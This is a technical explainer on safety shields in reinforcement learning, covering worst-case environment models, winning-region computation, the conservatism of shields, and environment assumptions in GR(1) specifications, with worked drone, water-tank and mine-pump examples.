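# Worst-case environment models and the conservatism of safety shields

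## What is a shield, and why does it treat its environment as an opponent?

A shield is a program that sorts an agent's possible actions into safe and unsafe ones and stops the agent from taking the unsafe ones, both during learning and in later use. In *Shield Synthesis* (2015), Roderick Bloem and colleagues defined the problem of constructing such a program automatically for reactive systems, meaning hardware and software that respond continually to inputs. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues then applied shields to agents that learn by trial and error in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). In *MENTOR* (2026), Anand, Chatzi and colleagues put a shield between a language-model agent and the tools it calls, for instance to book business trips under company rules.

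An action can be harmless in itself and still make an accident unavoidable, so a shield needs more than a list of forbidden actions. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before it reaches the edge. Whoever builds a shield therefore needs a model of what can follow each action. The model has to include the environment, which is everything that affects the outcome and that the agent does not control, such as wind, faulty sensors and other drivers. The standard construction treats the environment as an opponent trying to cause an accident.

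### The agent, the environment and the rule

In reinforcement learning, an agent chooses an action, the state of the environment changes, and the agent receives an observation of the new state and a numerical reward. Over many rounds it learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that should maximize the expected total reward. The agent has to try an action to find out what it does, and some actions do harm. In their overview article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Communications of the ACM, 2025), Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues point out that penalties for unsafe actions don't guarantee safety, even after training. A shield supplies this guarantee from outside the learning algorithm, either by restricting the agent to a list of safe actions before each choice or by replacing an unsafe choice with a safe one afterwards.

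The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states (one of which is the initial state), a finite set of actions, a reward for each transition, and a function P, where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. This probability depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier history.

Könighofer and colleagues use a running example of a delivery drone flying over a grid. Columns are numbered from west to east, rows are lettered from south to north, and the state is the cell the drone occupies. The agent picks a compass direction, but a southwest wind can push the drone off course. If the agent picks north in cell 4A, the drone reaches 4B with probability p and drifts northeast into 5B with probability 1 − p. Cells 5A and 5B contain a building.

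A shield enforces a rule called its specification. Researchers usually write it in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to propositional logic. "Next φ" holds at a step if φ holds one step later. "Always φ" holds if φ holds now and at every later step, and "eventually φ" holds if φ holds now or at some later step. The drone's rule is "always not in a building". Rules can also combine operators. For example, Alshiekh and colleagues use "always" and "next" to require that the valve of a water tank, once closed, stays closed for a few seconds. Anand and colleagues turn a travel policy into rules such as "if the distance check returns less than 500 km, then always no flight on that route" and "eventually a confirmed booking".

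The last of these rules differs in kind from the others. A rule is a safety specification if every violation occurs by some finite time, after which nothing can repair it. A collision is one example. "The drone eventually reaches its destination" is not a safety specification, because a drone that has not arrived may still do so. Such requirements are called liveness properties, and the basic shield does not enforce them. (Anand and colleagues can enforce theirs because every session ends. Their shield blocks the call that closes the session until the booking has gone through.) Adding a deadline turns the requirement into a safety specification. "The drone reaches its target within 30 minutes" is violated at minute 30 if the drone has not arrived, and adding a clock to the state makes "late and not there" one more unsafe state. Any safety specification can similarly be reduced to "never enter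 an unsafe state" by recording in the state how far a possible violation has progressed.

A real environment has far too many states for such an analysis, so designers build the shield from an abstraction, a simplified finite model. The abstraction can leave out many details but must keep every behaviour that matters for safety. For the drone, Könighofer and colleagues drop the temperature and even the delivery address, because neither is relevant to collisions. An abstraction is sound if it allows everything the real environment can do. It may also allow behaviour that the real environment cannot produce. Ehlers (2019) notes in *Safety and Reliability for Learning Systems* that the designer may overapproximate the environment in this way.

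### From probabilities to an opponent

An MDP becomes a game in one step. Take each action and look at the outcomes that have a positive probability. Delete the numbers, keep the outcomes, and let a second player choose among them. Write Post(s, a) for the set of states that can follow action a in state s:

Post(s, a) = { s′ : P(s′ | s, a) > 0 }

In the drone's case, the second player is the wind. If the agent picks north in 3A, the environment either lets the drone go to 3B or diverts it to 4B. If the agent picks east, the environment chooses between 4A and 4B. The diversion's original probability no longer matters, whether it was one half or one in a million. The result is a safety game, a two-player game in which the agent must stay out of the unsafe states forever and the environment tries to force it into one. The conversion need not be complete, and Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in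 *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, also compute shields for games that mix chance with adversarial choices.

In the drone game and everything that follows, the agent acts first and the environment responds. Alshiekh and colleagues instead let the environment move first. In the usual terminology, given in *A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis* (2025), a strategy is a Mealy machine if the environment moves first in each turn and a Moore machine if the agent does. The order can decide whether any strategy exists. For example, *Experimental Aspects of Synthesis* (2011) describes a system that must issue a grant in exactly those steps in which a request arrives. This is trivial if the system sees the request before acting, but impossible if it has to guess.

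### The winning region

The winning region is the set of states from which the agent can stay safe whatever the environment does. To find it, one works backwards from the accidents and collects the losing states. Let U be the set of unsafe states and start with L₀ = U. Each round then adds every state in which all of the agent's actions leave the environment a way into the set collected so far:

Lₖ₊₁ = Lₖ ∪ { s : for every action a, Post(s, a) contains a state in Lₖ }

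An action is unsafe if even one of its possible outcomes is bad, and a state is lost only when every action there is unsafe. Because there are finitely many states, the rounds eventually stop adding states to the lost set. The states left outside it form the winning region W. Hsain and Almuhammadi (2026) stress in *Shielded Analysis* that from each position in such a game, exactly one of the players has a winning strategy. Outside W, then, the environment can force an accident within finitely many moves, and no plan by the agent can prevent it.

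Könighofer and colleagues describe the drone's moves only for the actions north and east in the two southernmost rows. To finish the calculation by hand, we assume that the drone has only these two actions, that the building fills column 5 from row A to row D, and that a drone that reaches row E can no longer hit the building. North moves the drone one cell up and east moves it one cell to the right, but with a gust, either action moves it diagonally up and to the right.

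Round 1 adds 4A, 4B and 4C. In 4A, for example, both north and east can end in 5B. Cell 4D is not added, because north leads to 4E or 5E, which both lie above the building. Round 2 adds 3A and 3B. From 3B, north can end in 4C and east in 4B, both marked as lost in round 1. Round 3 adds 2A, where north can end in 3B and east in 3A. Round 4 does not add 1A, because north leads only to 1B or 2B, neither of which is lost. Since round 4 adds no cells, the computation stops.

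| Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | north, east | north, east | north, east | north | building |
| C | north, east | north, east | north | lost (round 1) | building |
| B | north, east | north | lost (round 2) | lost (round 1) | building |
| A | north | lost (round 3) | lost (round 2) | lost (round 1) | building |

The table also determines the worst-case shield, which allows action a in a state s of the winning region W exactly when Post(s, a) lies entirely inside W. The shield therefore blocks east along the diagonal from 1A to 4D, leaving only north, and blocks nothing to the left of the diagonal. The agent never gets stuck, because a state with no allowed action would be in the losing set.

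Cell 2A shows the effect of deleting the probabilities. A drone that starts there and always flies north crashes only if three gusts in a row carry it through 3B and 4C into 5D. With p = 0.95, that happens on one flight in 8,000. The game still counts 2A as lost, as it would for any p below 1.

### Reasons for assuming the worst

One reason to discard the probabilities is that they are often unknown. Könighofer and colleagues justify the worst-case view partly on the grounds that there may not be enough data to derive them. Estimating p requires records of the wind in that particular street, and an estimate that is too optimistic makes the drone look safer than it is. The game requires only a list of what can happen.

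Other agents are a harder case because their behavior can change after its frequencies have been measured. In an example from Pranger and Könighofer, an agent must cross a grid without being caught by a second figure, which walks a fixed patrol route. The shield's model leaves out the route and treats the figure as an adversary, so the guarantee would still hold if the figure began to chase the agent. Könighofer and colleagues likewise model a second drone as actively trying to collide with the first.

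The most general reason for treating the environment as an opponent is that the shield's guarantee must cover every environment that fits the abstraction. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield enforces the specification in every such MDP, whatever its probabilities and whatever the agent has learned. They also prove that no shield with this guarantee could block less. If the shield blocks an action, the environment player has a way to force a violation after that action. We can then construct an MDP in which every outcome that the abstraction permits at a given point is equally likely. A violation of a safety specification takes finitely many steps, and each step has a positive probability in this MDP, so the whole sequence does too. If the shield had allowed the action, the agent would have faced a risk of violation that nothing it did later could reduce to zero, in an environment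 that fits the abstraction and everything observed so far.

By this argument, the environment need not be hostile to be treated as an opponent. A drone that may run no risk at all of hitting a wall has to avoid every cell from which some series of gusts, however improbable, would drive it into one whichever way it steers. These are the same cells from which a hostile wind could force a crash. In a finite MDP, knowing the probabilities would not change the answer, because the states from which the agent can keep its risk at exactly zero are the winning region of the game. Modelling the environment as an opponent therefore means considering which events are possible and ignoring how probable they are. Könighofer and colleagues concede that this view may be overly conservative because it does not distinguish likely from unlikely events, but they recommend it where absolute guarantees are essential.

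Even an absolute guarantee is always relative to the abstract model used. If that model leaves out something that matters for safety, the shield cannot protect against it. Könighofer and colleagues list this among the key points of their article. A shield also cannot ensure that a camera has correctly recognised an obstacle. In a talk at ECOOP (2026), a programming conference, Könighofer described an accurate world model as the central assumption of shielding.

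The drone grid shows how this goes wrong. Its model contains only one wind, from the southwest. In 3C the shield allows north, because north leads to 3D or 4D and both are winning. But a gust from the northwest could blow the drone into 4B, and from there both remaining actions can end in the building. The proof by Alshiekh and colleagues does not cover this case. In their game the agent wins by definition as soon as the environment does something the abstraction rules out, so the shield does not have to guard against it.

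That gives designers a strong motive to put too much into the model rather than too little. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) describes a shield that bounds the risk of irreversible tool calls by language-model agents, using a list of the possible results of each call. The paper states that adding a result that never occurs can only loosen the bound, while omitting one that does occur breaks the guarantee. In a safety game, each added outcome gives the opponent another move, which can shrink the winning region but never enlarge it.

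## Why does a worst-case shield forbid harmless actions, and when does it find no safe strategy at all?

A worst-case shield blocks an action whenever its model contains some sequence of events after which the agent could no longer avoid an accident. If the real environment never produces that sequence, the shield has blocked a harmless action. In the extreme case, the opponent in the model can force an accident from every state, and the shield has no action left to allow. The hot-water tank that Alshiekh and colleagues use to explain their construction shows both effects with a little arithmetic.

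### The water tank

An agent controls the inflow valve of a 100-litre tank and has to learn which water levels keep the heater's energy use low. The valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second when open and nothing when closed. Between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and any level below 1 litre or above 99 litres violates the specification.

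The environment chooses the flows within these ranges. If the agent opens the valve, the level rises most when the environment lets in 2 litres per second and lets nothing out for the three seconds. That adds 6 litres, so opening is safe up to 93 litres (93 + 3 × 2 = 99). If the agent closes the valve, the environment can drain 1 litre per second for three seconds, so closing is safe from 4 litres upwards (4 − 3 × 1 = 1). The paper's shield enforces these two limits. The agent still has a safe action at the highest and lowest levels this allows. At 99 litres it can close the valve, after which the level cannot rise. At 1 litre it can open the valve, and an inflow of at least 1 litre per second makes up for any outflow.

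Once the agent has held a valve setting for three seconds, it can reconsider every second, so keeping the setting is less of a commitment than changing it. An open valve may therefore stay open up to 97 litres, and a closed one may stay closed down to 2 litres. As a result, whenever the valve is free to change, the agent has a safe choice at every level from 1 to 99 litres.

The game for this tank has 602 states. Of these, 600 pair one of 100 one-litre bands for the level with one of six valve states, which record the valve's setting and how much longer it must keep that setting. The other two stand for a violation and for behaviour that the abstraction rules out. In one of the 602 states, the tank holds between 3 and 4 litres and the agent could close the open valve if the shield didn't block it. The tank would run dry only if the level dropped by one band in each of the next three seconds.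 Alshiekh and colleagues concede that the level might just as well stay where it is for a second, but the shield blocks closing the valve because the abstraction permits all three drops.

Alshiekh and colleagues do not vary their numbers, but we can. If the pipe never delivers more than 1.5 litres per second, three seconds of inflow add at most 4.5 litres, and the upper limit rises to 94.5 litres. If the household never draws more than half a litre per second, the lower limit falls to 2.5 litres. A shield built from the original ranges would still enforce limits of 93 and 4 in such a house, so it would forbid opening the valve at 94 litres and closing it at 3, although neither action could do any harm.

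The loss hardly matters in this example because the blocked actions lie at the two ends of the range. Alshiekh and colleagues trained agents on the tank with and without the shield. Both found an optimal policy, but the shielded agents found it much sooner. Conservatism lowers the maximum reward an agent can reach only if the best policy needs a blocked action.

### Why extra environment moves never help the agent

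The tank limits widened when we removed some of the environment's moves. The same happens in every safety game, and the proof is short.

Suppose two games have the same states, actions and unsafe states U. In the second game, the environment has every move it has in the first and perhaps some more, so Post(s, a) ⊆ Post′(s, a) for every state s and action a. Let Lₖ and L′ₖ be the sets of states lost after k rounds of the backward computation in the first and second games. We claim that Lₖ ⊆ L′ₖ for every k.

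For k = 0, both sets equal U. Now suppose Lₖ ⊆ L′ₖ, and let s be a state that the first game adds in round k + 1. Then for every action a, Post(s, a) contains a state in Lₖ. That state also lies in Post′(s, a) and in L′ₖ. So every action in s also lets the environment move into L′ₖ in the second game, and s belongs to L′ₖ₊₁. Every state lost in the first game is therefore lost in the second, and the winning regions satisfy W′ ⊆ W.

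The first shield also allows every action that the second shield allows. If the second shield allows a in s, then Post′(s, a) lies inside W′. Since Post(s, a) is a subset of Post′(s, a) and W′ is a subset of W, Post(s, a) lies inside W, so the first shield allows a in s.

This is also why a sound abstraction suffices for safety. The real environment has at most the moves that the abstraction gives it, so a strategy that wins against the abstraction also wins against the real environment. *AbsSynthe* (2014), a paper on computing controllers for circuits, states this as a theorem for safety games and their conservative abstractions. The proof doesn't show how much an added move shrinks the winning region. A move that the agent can already counter leaves the region unchanged, but a tiny change to one number can empty it, as the tank example will show.

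### What "minimal interference" promises

Alshiekh and colleagues call their shield minimally interfering because they prove that no shield that enforces the specification in every MDP fitting the abstraction could block less. The shield may still block harmless actions.

For the tank, we can construct an environment of the kind the proof uses. Suppose that each second the valve is closed, the level is equally likely to stay in its band or drop by one band, which fits the abstraction. If the agent closes the valve in the band from 3 to 4 litres, the tank runs dry with probability (1/2)³ = 1/8. The agent can't change that afterwards, because the valve has to stay shut. A shield that allowed closing here would fail in this environment.

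The theorem does not guarantee that a blocked action is dangerous in the agent's actual environment. A shield made for the frugal household above could allow closing at 3 litres, but the theorem excludes it from the comparison because it would fail in other households. "Minimal" means minimal among shields that work in every environment the abstraction permits, and the more the abstraction permits, the less such a shield can allow. The proof would still hold if the abstraction were so broad that the shield blocked almost everything.

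A shield can be conservative even when its model is perfectly accurate. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Macák et al., 2026) restates the theorem for a single known MDP. A shield that tolerates no risk leaves every zero-risk policy unchanged, so in that sense it is as permissive as possible. The paper adds that it may still block most actions, because it rejects any action with even a tiny chance of a later failure. The experiments measured how often this happens. One type of agent ("greedy") maximized reward and disregarded safety, while another ("timid") had learned from modified rewards to prefer safe choices. The tasks were a five-by-three corridor with slippery cells and a pit, a drone delivery on a smaller and a larger map, and a power-management problem in which a device serves requests until its battery runs out.

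| Task | Agent | Chance of failure without a shield | Choices the zero-risk shield allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | greedy | 12.5% | 2.0% |
| Corridor | timid | 12.5% | 2.0% |
| Drone, smaller map | greedy | 24.0% | 20.7% |
| Drone, smaller map | timid | 1.4% | 55.4% |
| Drone, larger map | greedy | 91.2% | 16.0% |
| Drone, larger map | timid | 1.6% | 98.7% |
| Power management | greedy | 47.9% | 77.1% |
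| Power management | timid | 6.3% | 98.1% |

Heck and colleagues counted the allowed choices over the first 50 steps, so 2% in the corridor is a single choice. Without a shield, the two timid drones fail about equally rarely, yet the shield overrules one of them in almost half of its choices and the other in about one choice out of 75. How much a worst-case shield interferes therefore depends heavily on the task, and an agent's failure rate without a shield is a poor guide to it. The figures do not measure lost reward, however. An agent that keeps proposing the same blocked action has a very low percentage of allowed choices, even if a small detour would get it to its goal.

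### Likelihood

A shield's model can allow a wider range of behavior than the real environment has, as in the frugal household, and better estimates of the ranges would fix that. Shields can still be too conservative when every range is exactly right. The first reason is that the game ignores probabilities, so the shield excluded cell 2A of the drone grid because of three unlikely gusts.

The tank has such cases too. Suppose that the outflow in each second is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1 litre, independently of the other seconds. If the agent closes the valve at 3.9 litres, the level falls below 1 litre only if more than 2.9 litres flow out in three seconds, which has a probability of 0.1³/6, or one in 6,000. If the agent closes it at 4 litres, the probability is zero. The shield forbids closing the valve at 3.9 litres and allows it at 4, although the difference in risk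 is too small for a tank's owner to notice.

In a demonstration by Könighofer and colleagues, a drone has to deliver a package, and in each cell the wind has a 5% chance of pushing it off course. Without a shield, the drone learned to take the shortest and narrowest route, close to the buildings. With a shield that tolerated no risk over the next 20 steps, it learned to take the longest route, all the way round a building, and earned a lower reward. Shields that tolerated a small risk let it fly between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls.

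### Coordination

An environment usually contains several independent processes. In the tank, the inflow might depend on the pressure in the mains and the outflow on somebody taking a shower. The game gives control of both to one player, who sees the state and the agent's latest action and then chooses the worst combination. Just above 93 litres, opening the valve causes an overflow only if the inflow stays close to its maximum and the outflow close to zero for three seconds. If each extreme has a one-in-ten chance of occurring in any given second, independently of the other and of earlier seconds, the probability that both occur in all three seconds is one in a million.

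Independence only makes such a coincidence rare, though, so a shield that tolerates no risk would have to block the action even if its model included the independence of the two flows. Dependence between the disturbances can change this by ruling out some combinations. Suppose that a pump delivers more than 1.5 litres per second only while at least half a litre per second is flowing out. The level can then never rise by more than 1.5 litres per second, and opening is safe up to 94.5 litres. A model that lists separate ranges for the inflow and outflow loses this fact because it permits every pair of values. The ranges are correct and the abstraction is sound, but the opponent can combine an inflow above 1.5 litres per second with an outflow below half a litre per second, which cannot happen with the real pump.

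Treating other agents as coordinated opponents can reduce performance very little, though. Könighofer and colleagues trained their delivery drone alongside the second drone that the shield treats as hostile. The shielded drone never collided and needed a fraction of the training time that the unshielded drone took to reach a similar reward eventually. Pranger and Könighofer report a similar benefit for their agent that has to evade a patrolling figure. The shield keeps the agent out of the figure's reach, so the agent can concentrate on learning the route. In both cases there was enough room to get past the other agent however it moved. In a narrow corridor, a shield that makes the same assumption could block the only way through.

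### Coarse abstraction

Dividing the tank's level into one-litre bands also makes the shield more conservative. If the household never draws more than half a litre per second and the exact level is known, the agent may close the valve from 2.5 litres upwards. With bands, it may not close the valve even in the band from 3 to 4 litres. The level could be 3.2 litres and fall into the band below after one second. The game records only the band, so at each step the opponent can again choose a level near the band's lower edge. The tank can then drop another band in the next second and be empty after the third. In the game, it loses a litre per second, twice as fast as the water can actually flow.

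Merging states also weakens the agent, because the agent must find one action that is safe in every state in a cell. *CEGAR for Qualitative Analysis of Probabilistic Systems* (2014) describes this type of abstraction in general terms, as giving one player more power and the other less.

*Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the grid alone causes the problem. A point moves in circles around the centre of a square, where there is a round obstacle. There is no randomness, no opponent, and only one action. A point that starts outside the obstacle stays outside. The paper divides the area into square cells, each one unit wide, and marks the cells that touch the obstacle as unsafe. Because square cells don't line up with circular paths, each neighbouring cell contains some point whose path leads into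 a marked cell, so the computation marks that cell too, and eventually marks every cell. Describing each point by its angle and its distance from the centre solves this, whereas better knowledge of the environment would not. The distance never changes, so no path leads from an unmarked cell into a marked one, and the computation stops at once.

A finer grid can reduce this problem, but it takes more computation and can still leave harmless actions blocked. In a satellite model from the same paper, where the agent can also steer inwards and outwards, a square grid with 176,400 cells took 2 minutes and 41 seconds to process. It still marked a large area around the central obstacle as unsafe, although flying straight ahead was safe there. A grid based on angle and distance gave a tight fit with 27,300 cells in 10 seconds. Changing the coordinates depends on finding suitable ones, and for the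 satellite the researchers could use what they knew about its motion.

A related problem arises with states outside the range the model covers. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that computes shields for systems with continuous states. In its example, a player has to keep a ball bouncing by hitting it, and the grid covers only a limited range of heights and speeds. The tool can decide by sampling whether to treat everything beyond that range as unsafe. One of its samples is a ball that counts as stopped although it is 22 metres up and moving at a speed of 26. According to the paper, such states may be unreachable in practice, yet a single one among the samples makes the tool treat everything outside the grid as unsafe. The resulting shield forbids hitting the ball when it is already fast. If the user declares the outside safe instead, the shield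 allows more, but the user has to be right that it is safe.

### When the winning region is empty

The same causes that make a shield forbid harmless actions can leave it with no actions to allow. Brorholt and colleagues also tried to compute a shield for a cart that balances a pole. On a grid of 20 by 20 cells, the computation marked every cell as unsafe, but on a grid of 30 by 30 cells, it found a shield. The cart and the pole were the same in both cases, so an empty winning region can simply mean that the model is too coarse.

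The winning region can also be empty because no strategy is safe in the model's worst case. Suppose the household can draw up to 1.5 litres per second from the water tank. If the agent leaves the valve open, the opponent lets in 1 litre per second and takes out 1.5, which drains the tank by half a litre per second. Closing the valve drains it faster. Even a tank that starts with 99 litres drops below 1 litre after 197 seconds. The winning region therefore contains no starting level, and no shield exists.

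The tank itself may be easy to manage. If the inflow averages 1.5 litres per second and the outflow 0.75, an open valve fills the tank quickly, and the main risk is overflow. The opponent wins only because the model allows low pressure and heavy use to occur together indefinitely. If the environment helps, the agent can keep the tank safe starting from any level between 1 and 99 litres.

The collapse is also sudden. With a maximum outflow of exactly 1 litre per second, the agent can stay safe from every level between 1 and 99 litres as long as the valve is free to change. With a maximum of 1.01 litres per second, it can't stay safe from any level. The opponent needs up to 9,800 seconds, almost three hours, to empty the tank, but the safety game has no time limit, so the agent still loses. A designer who adds a 1% margin to the measured outflow therefore loses the whole shield. The same happens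 at the top of the tank if the model allows a closed valve to leak even a drop per second, because the level then rises when nobody draws water and the agent can't stop it.

These last cases all depend on the infinite horizon, which requires the agent to stay safe forever. If the maximum outflow is again 1.5 litres but the agent only has to stay safe for the next 60 seconds, the opponent can drain 30 litres from a tank with an open valve. A level of 31 litres is then enough, and every level from 31 to 99 is safe if the valve is free to change. Könighofer and colleagues suggest basing such a time limit on the length of the mission or the expected battery life. But 60 seconds of safety is little use for a boiler that runs for years, unless the agent can count on being in a good position when the time is up.

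Sometimes the specification is too strict. Suppose that the valve had to keep each setting for 50 seconds, with the paper's original flows. Opening it could then add 100 litres, so opening it would be unsafe at any level. The tank can also run dry if the valve stays closed, so the winning region is empty again. This time the cause is a rule against wear, which the owner might be willing to relax to keep the tank from overflowing.

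This problem arises in real systems as soon as their parts can fail. If the model says that a sensor may fail at any time, the opponent makes it fail every time, and Könighofer and colleagues note that this assumption is too pessimistic to be useful. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) works with probabilities instead, partly because there may be no policy that satisfies the absolute requirement.

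When the winning region is empty, the designer must either weaken the safety requirements, which Könighofer and colleagues recommend where possible, or assume that the environment will not make certain moves. The environment's winning strategy, called a counterstrategy, shows which moves it relied on. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis that tests shields in a driving simulator, argues that planning for the worst case is the only way to obtain guarantees as strong as a shield's, though it can limit the agent excessively. The thesis's experiments used a rather cautious model that matched the simulator most of the time. This was enough to enforce the specification in the simulator, but the proof holds only while the model is correct.

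## What does an assumption about the environment add to the game?

An environment assumption is a stated restriction on what the environment may do. In the example where the household can draw 1.5 litres per second, the opponent can drain the tank from any level by keeping the pressure low and the taps open for minutes on end. An owner who knows that nobody uses water like that can add an assumption that rules it out. The opponent then has fewer ways to win, and a winning region may appear where there was none, but the shield's guarantee covers only households that keep to the assumption.

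### Deleting moves or weakening the task

One way to build an assumption into a game is to delete the moves it excludes. If F(s, a) is the set of states to which the environment must not move after action a in state s, the permitted moves are

Post_A(s, a) = Post(s, a) \ F(s, a)

and the backward computation runs on Post_A instead of Post. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, use such deletions to repair games that the agent cannot win, and their algorithm looks for a smallest set of moves to delete.

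The other way to add an assumption keeps every move in the game but makes the agent's task easier. The requirement becomes an assume-guarantee specification, written "assumptions → guarantees", under which the agent must satisfy the guarantees only if the environment satisfies the assumptions. The agent wins a run if it stays safe throughout or if the environment makes an excluded move at any time.

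For a safety assumption, both methods give the same winning region as long as the environment always has at least one permitted move. Suppose the agent can win the reduced game, in which the excluded moves are deleted. It can use the same strategy in the full game, and if the environment ever makes an excluded move, the assumption fails and the implication is true whatever the agent does next. If the agent cannot win the reduced game, the environment can force an accident using only permitted moves. Since it always has a permitted move, it can then keep making them forever, so the assumption holds, the guarantee fails, and the agent loses the full game too.

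The methods can disagree if the environment may run out of permitted moves. *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, 2011) gives an example in which both sides have to raise a counter at every step, but the environment's counter stops at 10 and the agent's at 5. The agent breaks its rule first, yet the implication is true because the environment must break its own a few steps later. This would be absurd for a shield, since an accident would be excused because of a later event. *Conjoining Specifications* replaces the implication with a stronger condition, under which the guarantee must hold for at least one step longer than the assumption. Alshiekh and colleagues build a similar order into their game, where an accident counts as a loss unless the environment has left the abstraction by then.

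*Synthesis under Assumptions* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2018) defines an assumption as a non-empty set of strategies that the environment could follow, so a formula qualifies only if some environment strategy makes it true whatever the agent does. This excludes, for example, a formula that is true only if the agent eventually performs a certain action, because the agent can make it false by never performing that action. A winning strategy exists under this definition exactly when one exists for the implication, although it need not be the same strategy.

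### Assumptions nobody wrote down

Both methods start from a list of possible moves, and that list is already an assumption. As Aminof and colleagues point out, an agent that plans with a model of its world assumes the model is accurate. The tank's original outflow limit of 1 litre per second was such an assumption, and when we raised the limit, no shield existed any more.

The tank model also assumes that the valve moves when commanded, that the gauge shows the right level and that the tank doesn't leak. The specification states none of these assumptions. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) calls an environment "compatible" if it conforms to a shield's model in all such respects. Every shield relies on assumptions, and a designer can only choose which ones to state.

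Leaving a move out of the model is mathematically equivalent to stating an assumption that excludes it, but a stated assumption is easier to work with in practice. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that hidden assumptions make it hard to tell why a specification is unrealizable or why a shield keeps an agent from finishing its task. A second program can also check for violations of a stated assumption while the agent is running.

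### The GR(1) form

The most common format for writing such assumptions down is GR(1), short for "generalized reactivity of rank 1". Its variables fall into inputs, which the environment sets, and outputs, which the agent sets. A GR(1) specification has three kinds of condition on each side of the implication:

(θₑ ∧ always ρₑ ∧ infinitely often J₁ ∧ … ∧ infinitely often Jₘ) → (θₛ ∧ always ρₛ ∧ infinitely often K₁ ∧ … ∧ infinitely often Kₙ)

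"Infinitely often J" is short for "always eventually J": however long the run has lasted, J will hold again. For the water tank, the parts might look like this:

| Part | Assumption about the environment | Guarantee by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Initial condition (θ) | The tank starts half full | The valve starts closed |
| Transition rule (ρ) | At most 1 litre flows out per second | The valve keeps each setting for three seconds |
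| "Infinitely often" condition (J, K) | Again and again, nobody draws water | Again and again, the tank is at least half full |

In each turn of a GR(1) game, the environment moves first. Its transition rules can restrict the next inputs based on the current inputs and outputs, but they cannot refer to the next outputs, because the agent has not yet chosen them. The agent's rules can refer to both the next inputs and the next outputs.

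In most GR(1) tools, the arrow is a plain implication only for the "infinitely often" conditions. Initial conditions and transition rules become rules of the game, so they work like deleted moves. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) explains that the agent must therefore keep its safety guarantees at least as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions, even if the environment breaks some other assumption. This is why the agent loses in the counter example.

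The restricted form makes synthesis much faster. Synthesis from full linear temporal logic can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula. A GR(1) game with N states, m "infinitely often" assumptions and n such guarantees takes on the order of m × n × N² steps, each of which handles a whole set of states at once. N can still be very large, because each additional yes-or-no variable doubles it. GR(1) is also less expressive. For example, it cannot directly state "if p holds infinitely often, then q holds infinitely often". It can express assumptions that depend on the past if the designer supplies a small automaton to track it.

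### The mine pump

A standard example in this field is a pump that keeps a mine from flooding. The environment sets two inputs, high water and methane, and the agent switches the pump on or off. Running the pump in methane could cause an explosion. In the version by Georgescu and colleagues, the agent has two guarantees to keep:

- Always, if the water is high, the pump runs in the next step.
- Always, if there is methane, the pump is off in the next step.

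Without assumptions, no strategy is safe. If high water and methane occur together, the pump must be both on and off in the next step, so round 1 of the backward computation adds every state with both to the losing region. From any other state, the environment can bring about high water and methane together at the next step, so round 2 adds all the remaining states and the winning region is empty.

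The specification contains two assumptions:

- Always, if the pump has run for two steps in a row, the water is not high in the next step.
- Always, high water and methane do not occur together.

The assumption about methane and high water deletes one of the four combinations of inputs. Each of the other three leaves the pump at least one permitted setting, and none of the environment's remaining moves leads to the fourth. The specification is now realizable, and every state in which at most one of the two inputs is true belongs to the winning region. The assumption that pumping lowers the water plays no part in this. We could remove it and get the same shield:

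| Inputs now | Pump setting the shield allows in the next step |
|---|---|
| High water, no methane | on |
| Methane, water not high | off |
| Neither | on or off |
| Both | undefined, because the assumption excludes this case |

The shield lets the agent choose whether to run the pump whenever the mine is dry enough and has no methane. A synthesized controller is a single strategy, and the one that Georgescu and colleagues print keeps the pump off in this case, which can waste money. In their simulated mine, the price of electricity switches between 1 and 4 per unit, so an agent can save by pumping at the low price before the water gets high. The shield allows this even though it contains no information about prices.

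All of this depends on an assumption that Georgescu and colleagues adopt "for simplicity", but methane can still appear in a mine when the water rises. They use the assumption partly to test what happens when it fails.

### Why "infinitely often" assumptions don't help a pure safety shield

Suppose the household can draw up to 1.5 litres per second but infinitely often draws no water, since people do turn their taps off eventually. This assumption rules out the opponent's old strategy of drawing water without a break. It still doesn't produce a shield, because the opponent can empty the tank first and turn the taps off afterwards.

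The same argument works for every safety game. Let A be a set of "infinitely often" assumptions that the environment can fulfil from every state, whatever the agent does, and let W be the winning region without assumptions. We claim the agent can enforce "if A holds, the agent stays safe forever" from exactly the states in W.

From a state in W, the agent can stay safe whether or not A holds, so the implication is true. If a state s is outside W, the backward computation added it in some round k, so the environment can force an accident within k moves. After the accident, the environment switches to a strategy that fulfils A. The earlier moves don't affect whether A holds, because an "infinitely often" condition doesn't depend on any finite beginning of the run. The run therefore satisfies A and contains an accident, so the agent loses from s.

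The proof requires that the environment can always still fulfil A. A related property, machine closure, requires that every finite path can be extended to one that satisfies the fairness condition, so that a system can never "paint itself into a corner" (*Progress, Fairness and Justness in Process Algebra*, 2015). In a game, the environment must be able to extend the path this way even if the agent tries to prevent it. Without this condition, an agent could cause an accident, then make A fail, and still satisfy the plain implication. Under the usual reading of GR(1), the result doesn't need this condition, because the agent must keep its safety guarantees even if the environment later breaks an "infinitely often" assumption.

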